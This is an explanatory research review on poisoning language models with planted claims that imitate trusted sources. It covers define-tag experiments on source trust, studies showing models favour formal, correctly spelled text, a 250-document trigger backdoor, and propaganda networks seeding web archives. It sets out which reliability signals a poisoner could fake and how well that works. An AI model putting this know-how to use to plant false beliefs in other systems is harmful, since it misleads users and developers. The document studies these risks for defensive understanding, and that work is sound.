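# Poisoning language models by imitating the sources they have learned to trust

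## What does it mean for a language model to trust a source?

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change how an AI model behaves. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are vulnerable because their developers train them largely on text from the open web, where anyone can publish. Someone who wants a model to learn a false or slanted statement (a planted claim) can put it on many web pages and wait for a developer to collect them. This need not take a large number of pages. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of propaganda in web archives, cites a study that Anthropic published in October 2025 with the Alan Turing Institute and the British government's AI Security Institute, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models with 13 billion parameters. However, those documents taught the models to produce gibberish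 after a trigger phrase, which is different from teaching them a false fact.

Someone planting a claim can also make it look like it comes from a trustworthy source by using an institutional name, a sober style and clean spelling. This helps only if it changes what a model learns, and whether it can depends on how training works.

### How a model learns from text

A language model takes a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. For example, a GPT model given "The Space Needle is located in the city of" reliably predicts "Seattle" (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*). The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers.

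In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the weights start out random and the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text. At each position the training software looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really comes next, and computes a penalty called the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{preceding text})$$

Suppose a web page states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. If the model gave "Rome" a probability of 1%, the loss at that word is about 4.6. At 50%, it would be about 0.7. The software then calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves all the weights a small step that way, which is called a gradient update. In practice, each update averages over a batch of many documents, and pretraining is a very long series of these updates.

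Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts, often example conversations, and it uses the same kind of update as pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open models pretrained on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. The later stages that turn these models into assistants used a total of 45 billion tokens, less than one percent of that, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. Few researchers can afford to do that even once, let alone for every condition of an experiment, so they often study learning in fine-tuning or in small models. A planted claim makes up a far larger share of the text in these experiments than it would in the pretraining of a commercial model, so a result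 from one setting may not carry over to the other.

The loss formula has no term for who wrote a document or whether it is true, so a word in a medical textbook counts the same as a word in a joke. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) contrasts human readers, who adjust for the source as they read, with models, which "process all content as equivalent samples". The paper's example is Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, who appears online both in biographies and in memes about him no longer cooking.

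Developers can leave documents out of the training data, repeat them, label them or multiply their loss by some factor. Ettinger and colleagues sort web pages by estimated quality, and in one illustrative scheme they discard the bottom 40% and repeat the top 5% seven times, so the model trains seven times on a claim from a page in that top group.

Even without any intervention, texts that the loss treats equally can affect the model differently. The model predicts each word from the text before it, which usually contains hints about where the document comes from. An update can therefore lower the loss on the sentence about Rome in two ways. It can make "Rome" more likely wherever the Eiffel Tower comes up, or only on pages that resemble this one. The first changes the model's answers to ordinary questions, and the second mostly doesn't. Real updates mix the two, in proportions that depend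 on the weights at that moment and thus on all the text from earlier in training. So a model's past training on a source could affect what it learns from that source next, even though nobody wrote a rule for this.

### Internalizing a claim

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) calls a statement from a model's training text "internalized" if the model later answers related questions as if the statement were true. For example, if a user asks how to get to the Eiffel Tower, a model that has internalized "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" will suggest travelling to Rome rather than Paris. Asking for directions is a better test than having the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in", because the model has to use the claim rather than just repeat a familiar string of words.

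Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is informal. In practice, researchers measure internalization by asking questions that never appeared in the training text. They can't rely on training loss instead, because in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments the loss was essentially identical for two groups of statements even though the models internalized one group more than the other.

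A model's ability to recite a source also doesn't show that it trusts the source. The Atlantic Council's DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model whose training data end in December 2023. It gave the model the first sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed the article almost word for word. This is good evidence that the article was in the training data. It doesn't show how the model would answer a direct question about the laboratories, because a model can learn a text as an example of what RT publishes rather than as fact.

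Experiments on model weights also suggest that a model can store a fact separately from any particular wording. Meng and colleagues altered the weights of one layer in GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, to associate the Space Needle with Paris. After edits of this kind, the model also gave the new answer to rephrased prompts, while its answers about other subjects stayed largely the same. A poisoner would have to make the change through training text instead of editing the weights directly, but the result would be similar.

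A model trusts source A more than source B if it internalizes a statement from A more strongly than a comparable statement from B after seeing each equally often. "Trust" here refers only to this measurable difference and implies nothing about beliefs or attitudes toward the source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the process that can produce it implicit meta-learning, in which ordinary training changes how strongly a model learns from later examples without being designed to.

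### Reliability signals and who controls them

A model can learn about a source's reputation only through features of its training data. A reliability signal is any feature of a document that correlates with accuracy, such as a source name, a web address, a formal style or correct spelling. These features don't make a statement true. Correct spelling correlates with accuracy because publishers who check their facts tend to check their spelling too, but it stops indicating accuracy when someone checks only the spelling. Reliability weighting means giving a statement more or less influence depending on the signals it carries. A mimic is a source that carries the signals of trustworthy sources without being trustworthy.

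The danger from mimics depends heavily on who controls the signal. Whoever writes the text controls its author-written signals, such as tone, spelling, footnotes and a line that attributes a claim to a famous university. A trainer-attached signal is a label that the developer adds from its own records. For example, Gao and colleagues put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of pretraining. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the finished model would work without them. They computed the loss only on the page's own words, so the model was trained to use the label but never to predict it.

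The same string can be an author-written signal or a trainer-attached one. For example, "en.wikipedia.org" is author-written when a blogger types it into a post, and trainer-attached when the developer copies it from the log of the crawler, the program that fetched the page. A mimic can easily type the string into its text, but would have to place that text on Wikipedia for the crawler to log it as the source.

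### Three points at which a source's standing can matter

A developer's first opportunity to exclude a source comes before training, during data selection. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, reports that the developers filtered out domains under EU sanctions, including those of the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. Selection can keep a source out even when public web archives contain many of its pages. DFRLab counted nearly 10,000 archived pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation, but could not get Llama 3.1 to reproduce any of the site's content. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, though a model can also fail to reproduce text it was trained on.

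A source's standing can matter again during training, when the selected documents change the model's weights. The model might learn a document's claims more or less strongly depending on the signals the document carries about its source.

The last point at which a model can trust a source is after training, when it reads sources to answer a question, as chatbots do when they search the web. The model's weights stay fixed, so trust here means how much a retrieved page changes its answer. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed their answers hardly any more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. This finding is little evidence about how models learn from sources during training.

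These three points call for different remedies. An operator who finds a bad site among a chatbot's search results can block it the same day. DFRLab writes that the only fix for a claim already in the weights is a full and very expensive retraining. That is too strong for a single known claim, because Meng and colleagues could edit individual facts, but an editor needs to know which claim to look for. The three are also hard to tell apart from outside. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit of four chatbots in April 2025, found that 5% of 416 answers repeated Kremlin disinformation, and attributed these cases mainly to search results on topics that reputable outlets had barely covered.

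The central question about imitation is whether a model learns a claim more strongly during training when the documents containing it look credible. To find out, experimenters have to hold the number of exposures constant, because a document's appearance also affects whether it is selected for training and how often it is repeated. Under the illustrative Olmo 3 scheme, a well-written falsehood could enter training seven times and a badly written one not at all. The model would then learn the well-written one better even if signals of reliability had no effect on how it learned.

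The term "LLM grooming" can be confused with imitating trusted sources, but it usually means flooding the web with text. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) introduced the term to describe mass-producing and duplicating text across many websites so that crawlers carry it into training data. The sites that prompted the term were full of layout faults and clumsy machine translation.

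### Protection or opening

Reliability weighting could protect a model from falsehoods, but it could also give an advantage to anyone who can look reliable. Most junk and crude propaganda is easy to recognize, so a model that learns less from such text should pick up fewer falsehoods, and a poisoner should need more copies to get the same result. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise both possibilities, writing that teaching models which sources are reliable could be "hugely useful in the fight against misinformation", but also that models might be easy to poison with material that only seems consistent, such as a widespread conspiracy theory. Their concern is false claims that appear to support one another, but copying a reliable source's style is another way to poison a model.

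Which expectation is right depends partly on how imitating a trusted source affects the model's learning. Imitation could make the model internalize a claim more strongly than it would from an unknown source. It could only stop the model from discounting the claim, so that the model internalizes it as strongly as it would from an unknown source, but no more. Or it could have no effect. The invented figures below show how often a model might give the planted answer after training on the same number of documents of each kind.

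| Effect of imitation | Document that looks unreliable | Document from an unknown source | Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added bonus | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Escape from a discount | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| No effect: the model ignores the signals | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| No effect: the imitation fails | 5% | 20% | 5% |

If imitating a trusted source only lets a poisoner escape a discount, weighting sources by reliability does the defender little harm. The imitator does as well as it would have against an unweighted model, and poisoners who don't imitate do worse. If trusted sources receive a bonus, the imitator gains influence it could not have had over an unweighted model. Even then, it is not clear whether weighting hurts the defender overall, because true statements from reliable sources receive the same bonus, and a planted claim usually has to compete with them.

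An experiment that compares only credible-looking documents with shabby ones cannot show whether the model gives the credible ones extra trust or only discounts the shabby ones, because the credible ones have the higher percentage in both cases (30% or 20%, against 5%, in the table). Distinguishing the two requires a third group of documents, from a source the model has learned nothing about. Krasheninnikov and colleagues included such a group as a baseline.

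## Do models take in more from a source that has proved reliable?

In small fine-tuning experiments, models learn more from a source that has proved reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues described the main experiment in *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (2023) and added comparisons in a 2024 paper on implicit meta-learning. They trained a language model on text in which one invented source was always right and another was always wrong. They then gave the model new statements from both sources and measured how much it learned from each.

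### Two sources made from random strings

Krasheninnikov and colleagues used define tags, random strings of six characters that each stand for a source, instead of real names such as Wikipedia. A pretrained model already has many associations with a real name, and an experimenter could not tell which of them caused an effect. The tags mean nothing to the model at the start, so any systematic difference in how it later treats them must come from the experiment.

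The researchers used Pythia-2.8B, an open model from 2023 with 2.8 billion parameters. They took 4,000 famous people from a public database and generated six questions and answers about each, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They replaced every name with a random five-character alias. They also made the dates less precise, so "1812" became "19th century", because an exact birth date can identify a famous person almost as well as a name.

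A definition links an alias to a person and consists of a tag, the alias and the person's name, such as "mvokta xyz Cleopatra". Definitions and questions are separate training documents, so a definition never appears next to a question that it would help to answer.

In the first stage of training, the model trains 20 times on a set of questions, answers and definitions. For 1,000 people, a definition under the reliable tag names the person the answers describe. For another 1,000, a definition under the unreliable tag names one famous person while all the answers describe a different one. Using a definition therefore helps the model predict the answers if the tag is the reliable one, and makes its predictions worse otherwise.

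The second stage contains only definitions, all for new people and new aliases, with 320 under the reliable tag and 320 under the unreliable tag. The model goes through these 10 times, and the researchers then ask it all six questions about each person.

The table shows four aliases at both stages. The people and aliases come from an illustration by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, which shortens the aliases to three letters. The two tags are made up.

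| | Reliable tag ("mvokta") | Unreliable tag ("zulrid") |
|---|---|---|
| First stage: definition | mvokta xyz Cleopatra | zulrid abc Socrates |
| First stage: answers | xyz was a queen, born in the 1st century BC | abc was a king who lived in the UK and died in the 19th century |
| Before the second stage: the model's guess at an occupation | bgn was a king | qwe was a king |
| Second stage: definition | mvokta bgn Darwin | zulrid qwe Curie |
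| After the second stage: the model's answer | bgn was a scientist | qwe was a king |

Before the second stage, the model has never seen the alias bgn. When asked what bgn did, it answers "king", a sensible guess because the training data contain so many royals. In the second stage it trains on the line "mvokta bgn Darwin", and it can lower its loss on that line just by making "Darwin" more likely after "mvokta bgn". Training includes no questions about bgn, so connecting bgn with Darwin's life never lowers the loss. Yet when the researchers ask again what bgn did, the model combines the definition with what it learned about Darwin in pretraining and answers "scientist".

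When the alias qwe goes through the same steps under the unreliable tag, the model still answers "king". This example is simplified. In the actual results, the model got only some of the questions right for both kinds of alias, but it got more right for aliases under the reliable tag.

In the second stage, the statement that bgn is Darwin is true only according to the researchers' answer key, and the model would have trained on the same line if an adversary had invented it. So although Krasheninnikov and colleagues scored the second stage on correct statements, their result applies equally to a planted claim with the reliable tag, as long as nothing else in the training text contradicts it.

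### How large the effect is

Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times, each time with new random strings and a new division of the people into groups. They plot the gap between the tags in graphs and describe the differences in learning as "small but significant". The gap counts as trust in the sense defined above because the definitions under both tags appeared equally often and produced almost the same training loss.

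The accuracy figures include some lucky guesses. A question about gender has only two likely answers, for example, and the model scored above zero even on people absent from the fine-tuning data. To limit the effect of guessing, the researchers also asked directly about identity, with questions such as "What is the name of bgn?" The model had never trained on such questions and answered fewer of them correctly overall, but the gap between the tags was larger.

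In the first stage of this experiment, a bad record weakened a source's influence without removing it. The model answered held-out questions best when an alias had a definition under the reliable tag. It did slightly worse with a definition under the unreliable tag than with no definition, so the false definitions had some influence, even though their source was wrong every time and using them made the model's predictions worse.

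### When a mostly reliable source is wrong

Few real sources are always right or always wrong, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how often definitions under the reliable tag matched the answers, with the opposite record for the unreliable tag. At 95% reliability, 5% of definitions under the reliable tag named the wrong person, compared with 95% under the unreliable tag.

At 50% the tags carried no information, and the model learned definitions better when they fitted the answers, whichever tag they had. This confirms that the gap in the main experiment came from the tags' records and not from a quirk of the strings used as tags. The gap widened as the tags became more informative. At 95%, the tag mattered more than agreement with the other data. When the researchers asked who an alias was, the model was more likely to repeat a false identity from the reliable tag than a true identity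 from the unreliable one.

This is the closest published evidence that a mostly honest source can get a model to accept falsehoods. Each false definition under the reliable tag looked exactly like the true ones around it, so the model could recognize it only by its conflict with several answers in the same training data. The source's record still influenced the model more than that conflict did.

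However, the false definitions were contradicted less directly than most planted claims would be. The answers gave a century or an occupation that did not fit, but never named the right person. The model never named that person either when the researchers asked about aliases under the unreliable tag in the main experiment. The false identities therefore had no competing name, whereas many pages would directly contradict a planted claim about a well-known subject. The comparison is also with a source that was wrong 95% of the time, so it doesn't show that the model took in the false definitions more readily than it would have under a tag with no record.

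Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, compared two conflicting sources more directly. They fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. Each chatbot had two conflicting descriptions, one labelled "TechNews" and the other "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unlabelled descriptions that matched one of the two sources, showing which was right. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did. For these, nothing in the training text showed which source was right.

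| How often TechNews was right about the 40 chatbots | How often the model repeated TechNews about the other 20 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

TechNews was right three times out of four, but the model repeated its version 92% of the time instead of dividing its answers in proportion to the sources' records. If some of those 20 descriptions had been false, the model would probably have repeated them too.

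In this experiment, the model only had to recall a description. Berglund and colleagues also ran some experiments in which it had to behave as the more reliable source described, and the early results were inconclusive. The recall experiment doesn't show whether the model learned TechNews's version more strongly during training, or learned both versions equally well and favoured TechNews's when it answered. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' second stage distinguishes these possibilities better, because each alias has only one definition and the model has no competing version to choose from.

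### A bonus for good sources or a discount on bad ones?

The 2024 paper includes the baseline group that makes it possible to distinguish a bonus from a discount. Krasheninnikov and colleagues added 320 definitions to the second stage under a tag the model had never encountered, to represent an unknown source.

On direct questions about identity, the model did best on definitions under the new tag, second best on those under the reliable tag, and worst on those under the unreliable tag. The reliable tag should have come first if models take in more from a source with a good record, and should have done about the same as the new tag if they only take in less from a source with a bad one. On these questions, a mimic that copied the reliable tag would have had less influence than a source with no record. Krasheninnikov and colleagues write that they are unsure how to explain this. They describe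 it as a failure to generalize fully beyond the kinds of question used in training, which suggests that the reliable tag did better than the new one on the ordinary questions about birth, occupation and so on.

When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on both stages mixed together, the order changed. The model learned definitions under the reliable tag better than those under the new tag, as expected if models learn more from sources that have proved reliable. The gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was about as large as in the two-stage version. The researchers consider joint training the less clean demonstration, because the two sets of material can affect each other in unknown ways. Joint training is closer to pretraining, though, where a model sees a source's established record and its latest claims in no particular order.

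One possible explanation for the anomaly is that, in the two-stage version, the new tag is unfamiliar as well as having no record. By the second stage the model has gone through 1,000 definitions under the reliable tag 20 times, and it may process a line that opens with an unfamiliar string differently. Joint training removes much of this difference, since the model is trained on all three tags from the start. A tag that is as familiar as the reliable one but right only half the time would be a better stand-in for an unknown source. The experiments with partly reliable tags don't provide that comparison, because both tags' records changed together.

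The evidence that models take in less from unreliable sources is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they take in more from reliable ones. Models took in less from text tagged as unreliable than from text tagged as reliable in both training designs and on both kinds of question. Whether they took in more from text tagged as reliable than from a source with no record depended on the training design and, in the two-stage version, apparently on the type of question too.

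### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

The effect depended heavily on the order of words within a definition. It was clear when the definition ended with the person's name, whether the tag or the alias came first. When the name came before the alias, the model did very poorly on direct questions, and the tags made no difference to its answers. This matches the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A.

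The position of the tag also mattered. When the tag came last, after the alias and the name, the effect disappeared on direct questions and was weaker on the ordinary ones. This makes sense because the model predicts each word from the words before it, so a tag at the end of a line cannot influence how the model predicts the name and is less able to change what it learns from the name. Gao and colleagues' domain labels, described earlier, come before the page's text, so they can have this influence.

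The researchers report that the experiment also worked when they replaced each definition's bare string of three items with a tag followed by a sentence such as "According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra."

Larger models showed a stronger effect. Among the Pythia models, it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. The difference may have more to do with knowledge than with any special ability to judge sources. A model that doesn't know that Socrates lived in ancient Greece can't tell that a definition naming Socrates conflicts with answers about a 19th-century king. Current commercial models know far more than Pythia-2.8B, so if this explanation is right, they should detect unreliable sources more easily.

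Larger batches weakened the effect. It practically disappeared when each update averaged over about 16,000 documents, nearly the whole dataset. Developers of large models also tend to use large batches, so the two trends have opposite effects, and these experiments don't show which would be stronger in commercial pretraining.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found the effect in other language models, including Meta's Llama 2 7B and the larger models in the GPT-Neo family. On a second, harder dataset about films, books and other creative works, only the largest GPT-Neo model showed it. The results for T5-3B, a Google model with a different architecture, were weaker than the main text of the paper implies. According to the appendix, two-stage training on the creative works dataset produced no effect. Joint training produced something like the effect, but only while the model's accuracy was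 falling, and the researchers write that "it is not clear what is actually going on".

The effect does not require pretraining. It also appeared in a small language model trained from random weights on number puzzles. Each alias stood for a number below 100, and each question asked whether that number was in a list of eight. Definitions gave the correct number under one tag and a wrong number under the other. The effect was weak but statistically very clear over 50 runs. With more than the usual 12 training questions per alias, the model could answer nearly every held-out question, and correct definitions stopped making a difference. This suggests that a source gains influence only when its statements help the model predict something it couldn't otherwise predict.

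The researchers also reproduced the effect in an image model. The aliases were grids of nine handwritten digits, and the tag was a row of black and white squares at the top of each picture. Once the model had trained on at least 50 aliases of each kind, it learned much more from new examples with the reliable pattern. The effect therefore probably doesn't depend on language or on the design of language models.

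### Two proposed mechanisms

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose two explanations, which are compatible with each other. One of them, gradient alignment, concerns the training step itself. As explained earlier, each update moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on the current text. The gradient, written $\nabla$, is the list of numbers that gives this direction, with one number for each weight. After a small step of size $\eta$ that lowers the loss on a definition, the loss on a related question changes by approximately

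$$\Delta\,\text{loss}(\text{question}) \approx -\eta\;\nabla(\text{definition})\cdot\nabla(\text{question})$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The total is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and training on the definition then also makes the correct answer more likely. If the gradients are at right angles, the model learns the definition but its answer to the question stays the same.

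The hypothesis is that the first stage changes the weights so that definitions under the reliable tag are better aligned with their questions. To test it, the researchers computed the average alignment for a group of people:

$$\text{average alignment} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,\,j} s(d_i,\, q_{ij})$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in the group and $k$ is the number of questions about each person. The gradient for person $i$'s definition is $d_i$, and the gradient for that person's question $j$, together with its answer, is $q_{ij}$. The sum runs over every person and question. The function $s$ measures how similar two gradients are, and the main choice for $s$ was cosine similarity, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

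They measured this for second-stage definitions in a model that had completed only the first stage, so it had not yet trained on any of them. The alignment was still higher for the reliable tag than for the unreliable one. A third measure of similarity, the squared distance between the gradients, showed no difference or even the opposite. The researchers think this is because the gradients under the reliable tag were larger, which increases the distance between them even when their directions are similar. This exception matters little because the approximation above depends on the product of the gradients, which was also higher for the reliable tag.

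This is good evidence that the tag changes what the model learns at the moment of the update. It doesn't explain why the first stage has this effect on the weights. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the cause is training in small batches, which earlier theoretical work had found to favour weights at which the gradients of different batches agree. If so, the effect should be weaker with larger batches, and it was. But performance on every group of questions fell as the batches grew, so the experiment can't establish that small batches are the cause.

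The other explanation, selective retrieval, concerns how the model answers questions afterwards. On this account, the model stores definitions from the two tags slightly differently. During the first stage, it learns to look up those stored under the reliable tag, because they help with the questions. It then stores new definitions under that tag in a similar way, so it looks them up too.

If the model chose which definitions to use by checking their tags, it should have information about the tag when it answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they trained to predict which tag had introduced the alias from the numbers the model computes internally while reading a question. With the standard word order, the probe did no better than guessing, and it also failed to detect whether the alias had a definition at all. It succeeded when the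 alias came before the tag in the definition. Since the effect also occurs with the standard word order, the model probably doesn't produce it by checking a stored tag. In a July 2024 summary of the paper, Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete as stated. The model might still retrieve information only from where reliable definitions are stored and get nothing useful for the other aliases, but then it is unclear why the probe could not detect this.

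Which explanation is right matters if someone later discovers that a source was lying. If models stored the tag and used it when answering, further training could teach them to stop relying on that source, and its earlier claims would lose their influence together. If the tag only changes the original update, the claims may remain in the weights with no record of where they came from. The failed probe points towards the second explanation, though only for one word order and one small model.

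A simpler reading is that the model learns what the tags mean. If a source is always wrong, its tag works like the words "is not". On this reading, the model trains on "bgn is Darwin" and "qwe is not Curie", and the different results are unsurprising. The researchers tested part of this by replacing the tags with the words "is" and "is not" and skipping the first stage. The model learned the "is" statements better when they asked about identity directly, but not when they asked about attributes such as a person's country. The meaning of the words was therefore not enough to reproduce the whole effect. Still, most bad sources are wrong only some of the time, so the experiments with partly reliable tags are a better guide to them than the main result.

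### Work since 2024

Krasheninnikov's doctoral thesis, *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), presents the finding again alongside a newer one. Both come from fine-tuning models on data about people and aliases. The newer finding appears in a separate paper, *Fresh in memory*, by Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model from 2024, on six sets of aliases one after another. A linear probe could then tell aliases in the first set from those in the last with about 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

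A model can thus keep a trace in its weights of when it learned something, even without any reward for keeping it. The earlier probe found no trace of which source a model had learned from, but it tested a different model, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Timing can't explain the gap between the define tags, because the model trained on all the second-stage definitions during the same period.

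In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) studied a larger model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. They fine-tuned it on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, including one that used words beginning with vowels, and then trained it on example answers with a rising share of such words. It adopted this behaviour more strongly than a GPT-4o that had not been trained on the descriptions. This supports the general idea that earlier text can change the effect of later training, but the experiment does not test trust because the descriptions came from no particular source.

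*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) also tests cues of varying reliability. It fine-tunes models on 8,000 commonsense questions, and separately on mathematics problems, and measures how often the trained models follow a cue. On the mathematics problems, the researchers compared a small fine-tuning adjustment with one that had sixteen times as many trainable parameters. The rates at which the models followed the cue differed by at most 10 percentage points at every reliability level except one, where they differed by about 15. Learning to follow a cue evidently doesn't take much capacity. However, this rate measures how far a cue sways an answer, not how strongly a model learns a new statement that carries the cue.

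### From define tags to real sources

Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they used only toy datasets and that nobody has conclusively explained the effect. They describe experiments on the kind of data used to train real language models as an important next step. Their setup differs considerably from real training. A define tag is a single string in a fixed position, and in the main experiment it indicated perfectly whether a statement fitted the other data, whereas a real publisher's text contains many weaker signals scattered throughout. The difference in scale from pretraining, noted earlier, is especially large here because the second stage contained only short definitions, which the model went through ten times.

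The researchers' warning about poisoning, described earlier, also covers common misunderstandings and widespread biases that gain influence without anyone planting them. They think such risks may outweigh the benefits. The experiment shows how errors could gain influence, because the reliable tag became reliable by agreeing with the questions and answers in the training data, which the model had no independent way to check. If those answers had been false, a tag that agreed with them would have gained the same influence. On a subject that few others write about, one group could supply both the source and most of the text that makes it look reliable.

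## Which features of ordinary text make a model favour one claim over its rival?

Language models favour claims from formal, correctly spelled text over conflicting claims from casual or careless text, though mostly by a modest margin. The main evidence comes from *Formality is Favored*, in which Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on contradictory biographies of invented people. They used features that a model had already learned in pretraining, such as the style of a newspaper or a novel, rather than meaningless define tags. Their results are therefore closer to what might happen when a planted claim imitates an ordinary reliable source.

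### Two biographies for each person

Li and colleagues made up 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. To compare two styles of text, they gave each person a second set of facts that conflicted with the first on all five points, and presented one set in each style. They used GPT-4 to help generate 50 templates for each style, then picked five at random for each set of facts about a person, because varied wording helps a model learn facts.

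In the newspaper-style example, Olivia Hamilton, one of the invented people, is born in Nanjing on May 29, 2012. In the novel-style example, which opens with "Once upon a time", she is born in Paris on October 22, 1803. The facts are random, so neither style's version is more plausible on average, and pretraining gives the model no information for choosing between them.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, on all ten biographies of every person, going through them five times. They then compared pairs of short test statements, such as "Olivia Hamilton's birthday is May 29, 2012" and the same sentence with the 1803 date. The preference score for style A over style B is the share of pairs in which the model gives the version from A the higher probability:

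$$\text{score}(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(p(s_{A,i}) > p(s_{B,i})\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $s_{A,i}$ and $s_{B,i}$ are the two statements in pair $i$, and $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to a statement. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it doesn't. If the model gives the sentence with the 2012 birthday a probability of 0.003 and the one with the 1803 birthday 0.001, that pair counts as 1 for newspaper style. If the newspaper-style sentence is more probable for 801 people out of 1,000, newspaper style scores 80.1% on birth dates, where 50% would mean no preference.

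The score counts wins, not margins, so 0.003 against 0.001 counts as much as 0.9 against 0.001. It also measures something slightly different from internalization, because the test statements only repeat the facts in a new sentence.

### Formal text wins, by varying amounts

The table gives the score of the first-named style in each comparison. Birth dates have their own column because their scores were much higher than the rest.

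| Comparison | Birth date | Average of the other four facts | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 80.1% | 59.9% | 63.9% |
| Scientific report over novel | 75.5% | 58.4% | 61.8% |
| Newspaper over social media | 77.6% | 56.5% | 60.7% |
| Scientific report over social media | 76.0% | 55.0% | 59.1% |
| Correct over poor spelling | 74.5% | 55.7% | 59.5% |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 48.3% | 50.9% | 50.3% |
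| Social media over novel | 52.9% | 49.5% | 50.2% |

Claims written in the style of newspapers or scientific reports beat those written in the style of novels or social media posts. The two formal styles scored level with each other, as did the two casual ones, which suggests that the procedure doesn't favour whichever style comes first.

Formal style has only a small advantage, except on birth dates. On employers, for instance, newspaper style scored 52.5% against social media, and on majors the correctly spelled text did slightly worse than the misspelled text, at 48.1%. Li and colleagues give one figure for each comparison, without error margins, so the smallest differences might not appear again in a second training run.

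The preference for formal text also appeared when ten styles each gave a different version of every person's life. Models favoured textbooks, newspapers, scientific reports and Wikipedia-style articles over the less formal styles.

Other models of the same generation gave similar results, but the strength of the effect varied widely. Pythia-6.9B, a larger relative of the model in the main define-tag experiment, scored 77.3% for newspaper over social media but only 53.3% for correct over poor spelling, so a model can be very sensitive to style but barely affected by spelling. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek LLM 7B and Baichuan 7B, trained on Chinese translations of the templates, scored 57.2% and 60.1% for newspaper style, and both scored 58.8% for correct spelling. Li and colleagues suggest that differences in pretraining data and training methods may explain the spread.

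Within the Pythia family, the preference for newspaper style grew with model size. Li and colleagues interpret it as a high-level feature that emerges only in larger models. But larger models also tend to learn more from the same text, which may explain part of the trend. A model that had learned almost nothing about these people would score about 50% whatever its preferences.

The researchers also trained models on one style at a time, with no conflicting biographies. Every few passes, they tested whether the model assigned the true statement a higher probability than three random alternatives. The model learned faster from newspaper-style and scientific text and ended with higher accuracy. Correctly spelled text also had an advantage over misspelled text. Formal text may therefore help a model learn a claim even when nothing contradicts it, such as a planted claim on a subject no one else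 has covered.

### How much could wording explain?

The styles differ in wording as well as formality, which might explain these results. Some wording may make a fact easier to learn or recall, whatever the model has learned about the reliability of sources.

Resemblance between the training text and the test statements doesn't appear to explain why models favour claims from newspapers and scientific reports over claims from novels. The original test statements were short and plain, closer to a news report than to a novel, so Li and colleagues repeated the tests with statements in the style of a novel, such as one that places a birthday "on the unforgettable day of" a given date. If resemblance had produced the preference, novels should have gained from this change. Instead, the average score for newspapers over novels rose from 63.9% to 64.8%, and the average for scientific reports over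 novels rose from 61.8% to 64.2%.

The averages hide large changes on individual facts, however. For newspaper over novel, the score on birth dates fell from 80.1% to 57.0%, while the score on majors rose from 63.7% to 83.5%. Li and colleagues conclude that the style of the test has no significant effect. That is a fair conclusion about the overall direction of the preference, but if rephrasing a question can change a score by more than 20 points, the score on any single fact is weak evidence of how strongly the model favours a style.

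A later experiment on a different training method also shows how much a test's format can affect the results. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model trained on facts in a plain question-and-answer layout. It recalled 78% of them when rephrased questions used the same layout, but only 30% when the questions were in chat format. The control with novel-style statements addresses this problem for style, but there is no such control for spelling, because all the test statements were correctly spelled. Some of the 59.5% for correct spelling could therefore come from a closer match between the training text and the test.

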